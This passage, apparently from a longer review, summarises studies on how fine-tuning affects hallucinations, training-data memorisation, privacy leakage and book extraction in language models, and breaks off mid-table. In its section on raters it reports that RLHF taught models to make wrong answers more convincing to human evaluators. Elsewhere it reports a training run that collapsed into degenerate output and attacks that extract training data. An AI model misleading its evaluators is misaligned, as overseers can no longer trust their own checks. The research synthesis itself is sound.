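Goldberg guessed that training a model on true answers its own knowledge didn't support would teach it to make things up. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They trained PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized base model from Google, on short questions built from the public database Wikidata.

The researchers first had to find out which questions the model could answer correctly. They gave it each question under ten different prompts. For each prompt, they recorded the most probable answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question.

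| Category | How the base model answered | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most probable answer right under all ten prompts | 24% |
| Maybe known | Most probable answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| Weakly known | Most probable answer never right, but some samples right | 17% |
| Unknown | No right answer in 170 | 36% |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of about 6,000 questions with correct answers, keeping the size fixed and varying the share of facts the model didn't know. Training ran for up to 50 passes through the data, but accuracy on separate questions usually peaked after five to ten.

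The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the peak it had picked up most of the known examples and few of the unknown, and removing the unknown ones from the training set made almost no difference to its accuracy. With longer training they did real damage. A simple formula fits the results fairly well (R² of 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. Accuracy in that experiment fell by 4.2 points between the peak and the fiftieth pass, from 43.0% to 38.8%.

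Learning unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven types of fact that the training set left out, with a coefficient of −3.0. So a model that learns where an unfamiliar place is can get worse at saying who founded an unrelated organisation. Although every training answer was true, the model answered only 55.8% of the highly known questions correctly after 50 passes on unknown facts alone, compared with 98.4% after 50 passes on highly known facts.

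This is good support for Goldberg's guess and evidence against the objection that an unfamiliar answer would become just one more learned fact. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a possible mechanism, from work by Sun and colleagues, in which learning new facts makes the words of the new answers more probable even in unrelated contexts.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Gekhman and colleagues tested one model on one kind of short question, and stopping training early avoided nearly all of the harm. They point out that early stopping is harder when a training set mixes many tasks, each with its own best stopping point. They also used accuracy as a proxy for how often the model makes things up, which is reasonable when the model always answers.

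Training on maybe-known facts worked better than training only on highly known facts, the ones the model is sure of. Overall accuracy was 43.6% with maybe-known facts and 40.5% with highly known facts. Most of the difference came from test questions in the maybe-known group, where accuracy was 69.9% and 60.1% respectively. The training sets all had the same format, so the choice of facts changed how well the model used what it already knew. This is a larger effect than one would expect from the superficial alignment hypothesis.

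### Better training text and worse biographies

Chat models mostly write paragraphs, and one answer can contain dozens of claims. In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) scored biographies with FactScore, an automatic measure that splits a text into separate claims and checks each against Wikipedia. They first trained the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on biographies of 500 people and tested it on 183 people.

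The base model wrote some of the training biographies from memory and others with retrieved documents in its context. The latter were much more accurate.

| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | FactScore | Right / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Base model from memory | 39.1% | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Base model with documents | 55.4% | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| SFT on biographies from memory | 37.9% | 13.4 / 21.8 |
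| SFT on biographies written with documents | 35.7% | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO on biographies from memory, ranked by FactScore | 41.6% | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO preferring biographies written with documents | 23.5% | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Training on the more accurate text made the model less accurate, and the result in the last row is very poor. DPO trained the model to prefer biographies written from documents over ones written without them. At test time the model had no documents, and it made more claims than before, but fewer of them were right. Presumably it had learned what a well-researched biography looks like. Rich, correct answers written by human experts for a training set may have the same effect.

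In a larger experiment on ordinary chat training, Lin, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers from a public collection, then used DPO to make it follow instructions better. With a few examples in its prompt, the base model scored 53.1% on biographies and averaged 13.5 wrong claims in each. SFT on the human answers lowered the score to 44.7% and nearly doubled the wrong claims to 26.8. DPO lowered the score further to 42.3% and raised the wrong claims to 35.0, even though 72.9% of the time judges preferred the DPO model's general answers to the SFT model's. Meta's own chat version of Llama 2 scored 33.2%, with 43.6 wrong claims.

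Longer answers explain part of this increase. The number of right claims also rose, from 15.3 in the base model to 21.1 after SFT and 24.6 after DPO. DPO also increased the number of wrong claims on two other sets of factual questions, but the share of right claims rose on one and fell on the other. There is therefore stronger evidence that fine-tuning increases the number of errors per answer than that it increases the share of claims that are wrong.

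The reward in these DPO runs came from the model's own ratings of its answers, so a bias toward long, detailed answers can arise without human raters. Meta trained its chat model on human preferences, but that model differs from the others in too many ways to attribute its score to those preferences.

As a remedy, *FLAME* replaced the human answers with the base model's own for instructions that call for facts. It then added a second set of preference pairs, ranked by an automatic fact-checker that looks claims up. The resulting model scored 47.9% on biographies, 5.6 points above the standard recipe, and followed instructions about as well. Asked about Marianne McAndrew, an obscure subject, it gave a short answer, whereas the standard model gave plenty of detail and got much of it wrong. Still, none of the fine-tuned 70-billion-weight models matched the base model's 53.1% on biographies.

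### General preference data

Public preference datasets mostly record which answer somebody preferred, for whatever reason. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured how training on such data affects several kinds of behaviour. They used about 100,000 pairs from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and four small models, three from the Pythia family (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights) and one Llama model (7 billion). They tested each model before SFT, after SFT on the preferred answers, and after either PPO or DPO.

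The models got better at recognizing immoral actions. When the researchers described 983 morally wrong actions and asked whether each was against human morality, the models wrongly answered "no" 56.8% of the time at first, 38.3% after PPO and 40.3% after DPO, an average relative improvement of 31%. Truthfulness got worse, with accuracy on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA falling by 25% on average, mostly because of SFT. Toxicity hardly changed, but agreement with stereotyped statements about groups of people rose from under 40% to over 80%, also mainly because of SFT.

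Privacy leakage also rose, by 12%, this time mostly from PPO and DPO. The test used 1,800 conversations in which the user gave the model a personal detail, stressed that it was private and then asked for it. It doesn't measure whether a model reveals personal details from its training text.

The gain on the ethics test may be smaller than it seems. All 983 actions were morally wrong, so the right answer was always "yes". In the stereotype test, "yes" was always the bad answer. A model that had merely become more likely to say "yes" would improve on the first test and get worse on the second, which matches the results. Including harmless actions in the ethics test would have helped distinguish moral judgement from a tendency to say "yes".

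The experiments behind this fall in truthfulness and InstructGPT's apparently contradictory result differed in most important ways. OpenAI hired its own labelers, trained much larger models and had the models write out their answers. Li and colleagues used a ready-made dataset and multiple-choice questions, where a random guess is right 20% to 25% of the time. Lin, Gao and colleagues found that multiple-choice TruthfulQA scores barely moved even when training clearly changed how many errors their models made in longer answers. The 25% fall is therefore a reason for caution about training small models on general preference data, but a poor guide to how often a current chat model will get a date wrong.

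Li and colleagues ran the dataset's answers through a toxicity detector, which flagged 8.6% of the rejected answers and 5.7% of the preferred ones. SFT trains the model to imitate all the preferred answers, including the toxic ones. PPO and DPO can use the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, but they learn only the qualities that influenced people's choices. If people chose an answer because it was friendlier or more thorough, training also reinforces any false claim in it.

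### What raters can see

Li and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that the jump in stereotyping comes from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. In their explanation, labelers reward helpfulness and often mistake agreement for it, so training reinforces agreement. Sycophancy would be a serious problem for factual error, because a user who has a fact wrong needs to be corrected.

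Even raters who care only about the truth can reward a wrong answer if they can't tell it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators.

Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of a model's answers are wrong, and that raters accept 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. They approve of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 66% of answers. If training makes the wrong answers more persuasive, so that raters accept 60% of them, and changes nothing else, approval rises to 78%, and the errors that raters catch fall from 28% of all answers to 16%. A developer who ran a held-out test with the same raters would record a large improvement, although the model makes just as many errors as before.

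When training changes how many failures reviewers miss, a larger sample can't correct the resulting error. Someone who knows the right answers has to correct it after every round of training.

### Preferences from an automatic fact-checker

The best results on factual error come from changing the criterion for preferring one answer over another. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2024) used DPO, as the other experiments did, but had a program choose the better answer in each pair based only on whether the claims were true.

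A 7-billion-weight Llama model wrote ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. GPT-3.5 split each biography into separate claims, and a small model trained for fact-checking compared every claim with Wikipedia. In each pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share of supported claims became the preferred one. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so 288 people give up to 12,960 pairs. The researchers did the same with 900 questions about 150 medical conditions.

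They also tried a method that needs no reference text. GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and the base model answered it 20 times. If 14 of the answers were 1955 and six were 1953, one version would score the claim 0.7, the share of the most common answer. Another version would add the squares of the shares, giving 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Both versions rely on the finding that a base model's confidence predicts fairly well whether it is right.

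| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Biographies: claims correct | Right / wrong per answer | Medical: claims correct | Right / wrong per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the model's own answers | 68.7% | 13.5 / 6.5 | 62.7% | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Meta's chat model (RLHF) | 77.4% | 21.4 / 6.3 | 61.9% | 9.6 / 6.7 |
| DPO, claims checked against Wikipedia | 88.0% | 19.3 / 2.8 | 80.9% | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| DPO, claims scored by commonest answer | 78.3% | 11.7 / 3.5 | 70.6% | 12.9 / 5.3 |
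| Chat model, then DPO checked against Wikipedia | 82.1% | 20.0 / 4.4 | 66.7% | 11.9 / 6.2 |

Compared with the chat model, training on checked claims cut the share of wrong claims by 47% in biographies (from 22.6% to 12.0%) and by 50% in medical answers (from 38.1% to 19.1%). The paper's abstract gives 53% for biographies, which doesn't match the shares in its own table. The trained model gave slightly less information in biographies and somewhat more in medical answers. The confidence method improved biographies partly by having the model claim less.

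The same scoring program supplied both the training signal and the main test, so the model might have learned to score well without becoming more accurate. In Tian and colleagues' 2023 preprint, hired evaluators confirmed the gain by checking answers from the older Llama by hand against Wikipedia articles. They rated 58.2% of the biography claims correct after SFT and 84.6% after the fact-checked training. For medical answers, the share rose from 66.2% to 83.8%. Some of the gain may have come from sacrificing style, since in the published version GPT-4 judged the fact-checked model more fluent than the SFT model only a third of the time.

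The gains shrank when the researchers started from a finished chat model, which is what most companies have. The share of wrong medical claims then fell only from 38.1% to 33.3%. Training on one subject and testing on the other helped even less. After training on biographies, the chat model still got 36.5% of medical claims wrong. A developer therefore can't assume that an error rate achieved on famous people will hold for drug doses, let alone for private individuals, who have no Wikipedia page to check against.

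No human labeled the training set, but people could have. Tian and colleagues cite professional fact-checkers who took about nine minutes per biography and charged about $2,000 for 505 of them. At those rates, checking all 2,880 training biographies by hand would take 432 hours and cost around $11,400, a small sum for a large AI company. Labels that recorded whether each claim was true made the difference. The automatic checker based those labels on Wikipedia, which volunteers wrote, so they depended on human work here too.

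### Teaching a model to say it doesn't know

Gekhman and colleagues also tested the "I don't know" labels that can get round Goldberg's problem. They took the training set that was half known and half unknown and replaced every unknown answer with those words. The sorting was automatic, from Wikidata's answers and the 170 attempts per question. Their results convert into outcomes per 100 test questions:

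| Training | Right | Wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers, stopped at the peak | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
| True answers, 50 passes | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, stopped at the peak | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts, 50 passes | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabeling removed about 60% of the wrong answers, but also about seven right answers per hundred questions. It also made overtraining much less harmful, since accuracy on the questions the model did answer stayed at 61.8% to the end of training. That is a very good tradeoff for a training set of about 6,000 examples, and probably the best evidence that a small set of labels can substantially reduce factual error.

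The model is still wrong on 38% of the questions it answers. Under the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with a penalty of one point per error, relabeling raises the total per hundred questions from −14 to about +14. With a penalty of three points, the total after relabeling is still about −31, and a model that never answered would do better. Withholding 41 answers in a hundred might be acceptable in a medical reference tool, but a general assistant that did this would soon lose its users, and its developer would be tempted to train it to stop withholding answers.

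An experiment by Kang and colleagues (2024), cited by Gekhman and colleagues, helps explain why fine-tuning works with so few labels. When a fine-tuned model is given an unfamiliar question, it imitates the answers paired with unfamiliar examples in its training set. It answers confidently if those answers were confident, and tends to abstain if they were "I don't know". The model must therefore already have some signal of unfamiliarity, and the labels determine how it responds to that signal. This fits Laubrock's finding that fine-tuning can repair errors where the model has the information but fails to use it.

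The method is much harder to apply to long answers, where one paragraph may mix known and unknown facts and no single label fits. *FLAME* partly addresses this by shortening answers about unfamiliar subjects.

### Errors about facts the model knows

Abstention labels rest on the assumption that a model errs mainly when it lacks knowledge. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues tested more recent models, without training them, on questions that models often get wrong despite having the relevant knowledge. They wrote 2,925 descriptions that fit two similar scientists equally well, added to each a fact that rules out one of the two, and asked which scientist was described. In the paper's example, the candidates are Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein, and the added fact is that the physicist "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", but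 a model may still answer Einstein.

Separately, they asked each model about the deciding fact for both candidates. Web search and other tools were off throughout.

| Model and setting | Wrong choices | Share of those where the model knew both facts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 55% |
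| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high thinking | 3.2% | 80% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 53% |

The model had answered both separate questions correctly in between 36% and 80% of the errors, and both incorrectly in at most 5.5%. When the prompt included full profiles of the two scientists, six of the eight settings made no errors, so the models could compare the candidates when given the facts. Gemini helped to write the questions, so its low error rates are hard to compare with the others.

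Hu and colleagues attribute this to frequent associations in the pretraining text. In their model, the odds of the tempting answer over the right one grow with how much more often the pretraining text paired the tempting name with that kind of fact. Their proof assumes that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidates, which is close to assuming the result. The simplest version of the explanation, that fame alone causes the errors, also failed their test, because every model erred less when the wrong scientist was the more famous one. The researchers conclude that the errors come from links between particular people and particular awards, fields or institutions, but this remains a conjecture because they can't inspect these products' pretraining data.

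Models made the same kind of mistake on a set of 500 everyday questions where the prompt contained all the information needed to answer. In one of the paper's examples, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and many models recommend walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

These errors are hard to fix with the methods that worked best elsewhere. A developer who sorts training questions by whether the model can answer them when asked each one separately would class most of these facts as known and train the model to answer confidently. Letting models think longer before answering helped some a great deal, cutting Claude's errors by about three quarters, but it did little for GPT-5.2 and made Gemini slightly worse.

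Detecting the errors afterwards from the model's own signals is also hard. Hu and colleagues tested detectors on answers from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1. Some read the model's internal states, and others measured how much its repeated answers disagreed. Given one wrong answer and one right one, the detectors identified the wrong one between 53% and 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were often wrong with full confidence, which left few signs of error to detect. A checker that could compare both scientists' complete profiles succeeded 98.7% of the time, but it had access to the right answer.

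## Tests for leakage of personal and confidential text

A chat model that gives out a private person's phone number does more harm if the number is correct. The checks against reference text that reduced factual errors can't catch this failure. How labels can help depends on where the model got the information.

A model may have memorised personal details from web pages during pretraining, and the developer usually has no list of them. It may have learned confidential text in later training, for example when a hospital fine-tunes it on patient letters or a developer trains it on customers' conversations. It may also reveal private information from the current prompt, such as an email or a note saved from an earlier conversation, to someone who shouldn't have it.

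Refusals learned from labels work best for facts in the prompt. The prompt usually also identifies the intended recipient, so the model only has to determine whether that recipient should receive the fact. If the model has memorised phone numbers or patient letters, a refusal can block a direct request, but the text stays in the weights. In fine-tuning, the labels themselves may also be the confidential text.

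### How researchers measure memorisation

The basic method is to have a model generate text and then search for that text in its training data. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) reports that this test on GPT-2 found 32 memorised passages with contact details, half for businesses and half for private individuals. One memorised string had appeared in only one training document. GPT-2 also reproduced material that had since disappeared from the internet.

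*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) found that memorisation grows with the size of the model, the number of copies of a passage in the training data and the amount of preceding text in the prompt. Each relationship is log-linear, so every tenfold increase adds roughly the same amount of memorisation. Developers can reduce the number of copies by removing duplicates before pretraining, but they have been making models larger. Tests with short prompts will miss some of what a model has memorised, because longer prompts extract more of it.

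Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that outsiders could extract training text from ChatGPT, a deployed chat model, even after its alignment training.

Matching a model's output to real text can also overstate memorisation. Many companies build email addresses from first and last names, so a model can produce a correct address it has never seen. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) re-examined this kind of leakage in 32 languages and concluded that cues in the prompt explain most of the earlier results better than memorisation does. The person whose address is revealed may not care which explanation is right, but it affects how the failure can be corrected, because if the model guessed the address, there is no training document to delete.

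To account for guessing, Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, count an example as memorised if the model trained on it can complete it and a model that never saw it can't. They accept a completion with errors if the number of single-character changes needed to correct it is at most 10% of the length of the longer of the completion and the original. This tolerance suits code better than contact details, because a ten-digit phone number with one wrong digit would be accepted even though it would reach someone else.

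### Refusals and memorised contact details

Under ordinary use, chat models leak less than base models. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) reports that the chat versions of Llama 2 leaked much less training data than the base versions. Fine-tuning the models again for particular tasks had no consistent effect on leakage and sometimes increased it, which the paper presents as evidence that the models still contained the memorised information.

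In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) tested whether three finished chat models would reveal the email addresses of 200 people from Enron, the energy company whose internal email became public during a federal investigation. They left out addresses that follow an obvious pattern from the person's name. The smallest model, Qwen3-8B, refused 86% of the time and gave one of the 200 addresses.

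The researchers then trained each model with reinforcement learning on 1,052 short factual questions, such as when a celebrity was born. The questions contained no email addresses, and the reward depended only on whether the reply included the right answer.

| Model | Addresses recalled, of 200 (before / after) | Refusal rate (before / after) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 / 10 | 86.3% / 81.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 10 / 27 | 12.9% / 7.3% |
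| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 31 / 74 | 8.8% / 8.8% |

DeepSeek's recall more than doubled, but it refused exactly as often as before, so a developer who checked only refusal rates would have missed the increase. The models weren't inventing more addresses. None of them produced any of the 100 fictional addresses included as a control, and about 82% of the addresses DeepSeek gave in a broader test were real, both before and after training.

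This result is unwelcome for anyone trying to reduce factual errors, because the most successful training for that purpose, which used only about a thousand labelled questions, also rewarded correct facts. A model that gets better at retrieving obscure facts apparently gets better at retrieving obscure addresses too.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Zhang and Mireshghallah report each model at the point in training where its recall was highest, and they count an address as recalled if any of several attempts produced it. They used no penalty for moving away from the starting model, whereas InstructGPT had one. Their reward also gave "I don't know" the same small credit as a wrong answer, so it did not encourage the models to abstain. The experiment doesn't test whether a reward that penalised errors would have affected private details differently. It also covers only one kind of personal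 data, from one company's archive that has been public for years.

### Whether models memorise their labels

Human labels often come from real users, so preference data may contain whatever those users typed. Pappu and colleagues followed such data through each stage of RLHF. They had a larger model write 6,554 short Python programs, 2,992 of which opened a file. In half of those 2,992, they inserted one of 100 invented file paths that included a person's name and project to resemble personal data. They then trained small code-completion models on the programs in different ways.

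| Training | Ordinary code examples memorised | Personal-looking file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on the examples | 17.6% | 50% |
| Examples used to train a reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.9% | 0% |
| Direct preference learning, 2 billion weights | 18.2% | 0.6% |
| Direct preference learning, 7 billion weights | 19.5% | 0.6% |

The reward model partly keeps its training texts from reaching the chat model, because it passes on only a score, and only for passages that the chat model produces itself. IPO, a direct method related to DPO, trains the chat model on the preferred texts themselves. The IPO runs used Gemma models and the others used Gemini Nano, so the comparison isn't perfect. The IPO models also reproduced hardly any of the personal-looking paths, so IPO's disadvantage was almost entirely in ordinary code.

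The reward model itself does memorise. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same reward model on 25 different subsets of each of two public preference datasets, to compare its accuracy on pairs it had and hadn't seen. It was more accurate on most pairs when they were in its training set. In one dataset, the reward models learned the preferences of a group of less educated raters, most of whom the collectors had recruited in a separate round. A company that publishes its reward model may therefore reveal something about its raters, even if its chat model does not.

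RLHF removes some of the text that a model memorised during supervised fine-tuning. Pappu and colleagues' model had memorised 319 code examples, and between 43% and 47% of them remained memorised after reinforcement learning, although the paper's abstract says a majority did. How often the model reproduced the personal-looking file paths depended on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a strong penalty, it still reproduced them in 54.8% of completions, as it had before, but the rate fell to 12.6% with the weakest penalty.

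That is a large reduction, and the training that produced it had nothing to do with privacy. But a weak penalty is risky. In another run at the same setting, the model learned to output only the symbol that begins a comment in Python. These tests also looked only at the model's most probable completion, so a path that no longer appeared might have become the second most probable.

Other evidence on later training is mixed. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) studied a model that fills in blanks instead of writing from left to right. Most of the personal data from a first round of fine-tuning survived a second round of instruction training. The paper suggests that short strings of digits survive better than email addresses because ordinary text does little to overwrite them. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language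 Models* (2026), supervised fine-tuning raised leakage on a synthetic dataset but lowered it on a small set of pathology records, probably because the model saw too few repetitions to memorise anything new.

A broader definition of memorisation gives much higher estimates. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, generated a million texts with OLMo 2 and compared them with the 939,000 examples from its supervised fine-tuning. They found almost no matches when they compared strings of characters, using a smaller sample of 100,000 texts, but at least ten times as much memorisation when they compared meanings. One match was a mathematics question with the same numbers and right answer as the original but different wrong choices. They then fine-tuned a fresh base model on about 930,000 of the generated texts. It scored 78% on GSM8K, against 74% for a model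 trained on the original data, but was clearly worse at following precise instructions.

This is a real leak for a company that regards its training data as a trade secret, since a competitor could recover much of the data's value without copying a sentence. The near-zero result is more relevant for personal data, because a patient letter with the wrong name and illness does not expose the patient. Barbero and colleagues also did not test a model that had never seen the examples, so some of the matches may reflect similar questions in the pretraining data.

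Researchers found that a model reproduced some questions from its reinforcement learning data word for word, which surprised them because that stage doesn't train the model to predict the question. Pappu and colleagues had earlier found the same thing in fewer than 0.5% of prompts after 70 passes through the data.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model memorise text that no person wrote. According to *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026), false facts that models generated during training became more probable afterwards, while comparable false facts left out of training did not. The effect was just as strong when the model retracted the claim later in the same answer. If a model by chance makes a false claim about a real person, such as the accusation against Lemley, training on that answer could make the mistake persist.

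### Adding and removing people's data

A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' data will sometimes add data from new customers and delete other customers' data on request. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, studied how this affects the privacy of the remaining customers. They inserted email addresses from the Enron archive into Wikipedia text, each address once, and fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion weights) on the result. They then gave each model the same 25,000 prompts, taken at random from web text, to see which addresses it would reproduce.

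The model did not produce some addresses soon after being trained on them, but did produce them later in training. In some settings, these made up as much as a third of the memorised addresses. The cause was usually later training text that shared part of the address, such as the first name. When the researchers removed the overlapping text and repeated that stretch of training, the model still produced only 10 of 177 such addresses. Addresses that the model seemed to have forgotten also reappeared after it was trained on similar ones, so a passage may remain in the model even if one test fails to find it.

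To test the effect of adding data, the team trained ten models, the first on 10% of the addresses, the next on 20%, and so on up to all of them. The model trained on half the addresses leaked 57, and the model trained on all of them leaked 283. The full model had more addresses to leak, but it also leaked more than seven times as many of the original 10% as the model trained on those alone. Across the experiment, adding other people's addresses increased the leakage of existing ones in 41 of 45 comparisons.

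Deletion had a similar problem. Borkar and colleagues removed from the fine-tuning data every address the model had produced, fine-tuned the original model again, and repeated the test. The removed addresses no longer appeared, but new ones did, and it took four rounds before the same prompts produced none. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the new addresses, because models retrained without any deletions produced fewer of them. The first model had already been close to producing the newly exposed addresses.

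Retraining without someone's data is the most thorough correction available for that person, but this experiment shows that it can expose someone else's data. The company would have to test for everybody's data after each deletion, not just the data of the person who complained. The models were small and their training data had a high concentration of email addresses, so the sevenfold increase is weak evidence of the size of the effect in a current product. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning could uncover pretraining data in the same way, but they had chosen addresses that the base models did not already reproduce. Zhang and Mireshghallah's result is more direct evidence that fine-tuning can uncover pretraining data.

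### Private facts in the conversation

In one of the 493 test scenarios in PrivacyLens, a bank manager asks his AI assistant to send his son some tips on saving for a school project. The assistant looks through the manager's notes and finds a customer's account balance. The balance doesn't belong in a message to his son, even though the manager is allowed to see it and it isn't stored in the model's weights. Under this approach to privacy, which researchers call contextual integrity, whether sharing a fact is appropriate depends on whom it concerns, who shares it and who receives it.

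Finished chat models often judge these cases well. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1-mini was right in 95.5% of the scenarios and GPT-4o in 95.3%, but GPT-3.5 Turbo in only 64.5%. GPT-4.1-mini still approved the wrong disclosure in 22 of the 493 scenarios.

Training aimed at privacy can improve such judgements with few examples. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first had models reason about whether each disclosure suited its context, which lowered leakage but made the models modestly less helpful. To reduce that loss, the researchers used a reward that penalises inappropriate disclosures and credits appropriate ones, so that a model can't score well by withholding everything. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) describes a very similar method, possibly the same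 work, trained on about 700 synthetic examples. It reports a substantial fall in inappropriate disclosure on PrivacyLens without a loss of usefulness. This is about the best case in privacy for a small set of labels, which makes sense because the prompt contains everything the model needs for the decision.

Labels can also undo a model's tendency to protect private information. General preference training raised disclosure of details from the conversation by 12% in the small models that Li and colleagues tested. Goel and colleagues fine-tuned six chat models on 3,000 synthetic exchanges with an office assistant. The assistant did the same tasks in both versions of the answers, but in one it used any accessible emails, files and logs without asking, while in the other it asked before using information from elsewhere.

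| Model | Right on PrivacyLens before | After training on proactive answers | After training on cautious answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.1% | 5.6% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.5% | 50.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.3% | 11.9% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.2% | 1.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.5% | 39.6% | 65.8% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 72.4% | 24.6% | 62.0% |

The model that wrote the proactive answers was instructed to cross boundaries between contexts and to name the privacy norm that each answer violated, so the paper is generous in calling the answers benign. They look harmless, but they are examples of the behavior that the test then measures. The paper's text also understates the decline after cautious training, putting it at under 1.5% when the paper's table shows drops of 16 points for GPT-4o and 13.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini.

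As Goel and colleagues used PrivacyLens, the model only judges whether it may include a private fact, answering yes or no, and the right answer is apparently always no. Guessing would score 50%, so GPT-4o-mini's score of 1.6% means it had come to say yes to nearly everything. That might reflect a changed view of privacy or just a stronger tendency to agree, and Li and colleagues' ethics test has the same ambiguity. In a second test, the models wrote actual messages with a user's stored personal details available, and another model checked what they revealed. The average decline there was 15%, which is still serious but much smaller.

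Results with ordinary public datasets are more relevant to what companies do. After training on 3,000 conversations about people's feelings, GPT-4o-mini's PrivacyLens score fell by 24%, from 84% to about 64%. Customer-service conversations lowered it by 17%, and code with added statements that print internal values lowered it by 20%. School math problems made almost no difference. None of these datasets was about privacy, and someone reading them would have had little reason to expect the decline.

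The usual checks did not reveal the decline either. For the models trained on emotional and customer-service conversations, scores changed by at most 2% on a test of harmful requests and held steady or improved on a test of common-sense questions. Removing the 10% of training examples that seemed most damaging, judged by a model's internal states, reduced GPT-4o-mini's decline from 24% to 15%. Mixing the proactive answers half and half with cautious ones reduced the decline they caused from 98% to 65%.

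Putting up to 256 examples of proactive help in the prompt had no significant effect on privacy, so the damage came from changing the weights. The firm that fine-tunes a model is often not the one that trained it. OpenAI lets customers fine-tune its models, and a shop that adapts one to answer complaints could remove much of OpenAI's privacy training without changing any label meant to protect people.

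## Extraction tests on copyrighted books

Copying from books is easier to test than leakage of private text, because anyone can buy the book and compare it with what a model writes. In lawsuits over training data, authors tend to describe language models as giant copying machines, while technology companies say the weights hold only statistical correlations. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested both descriptions on 200 books and 14 models whose weights anyone can download. (Lemley is the law professor whom ChatGPT 3.5 falsely accused.)

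### The probability of a passage

The researchers took 100 tokens from a book and calculated how likely a model was to produce the last 50 exactly, given the first 50. The probability of the whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

p = p(x₅₁ | x₁ … x₅₀) × p(x₅₂ | x₁ … x₅₁) × … × p(x₁₀₀ | x₁ … x₉₉)

One pass through the model gives all 50 token probabilities, so researchers don't have to generate thousands of answers and count the copies. If each probability is 90%, the product is about 0.5%. Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1%, or one success in 1,000 tries on average, which requires an average of about 87% per token.

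A model falls far below that level on prose it hasn't memorised. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 on a novel published in 2025, after the model's training ended. Apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations, none of the novel's roughly 62,000 passages reached a probability of 10⁻¹³ per cent. They also tested Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, on a book of essays by Ta-Nehisi Coates. It could reproduce only quotations that are widespread online, such as verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama.

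The researchers repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, then measured what share of the book's characters fell inside at least one extractable continuation. The table shows that share for the first Harry Potter novel and for *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the authors who sued Meta. All three models were trained on both books.

| Model | Book | Probability at least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
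|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | *Harry Potter* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1, 65 billion | *Harry Potter* | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
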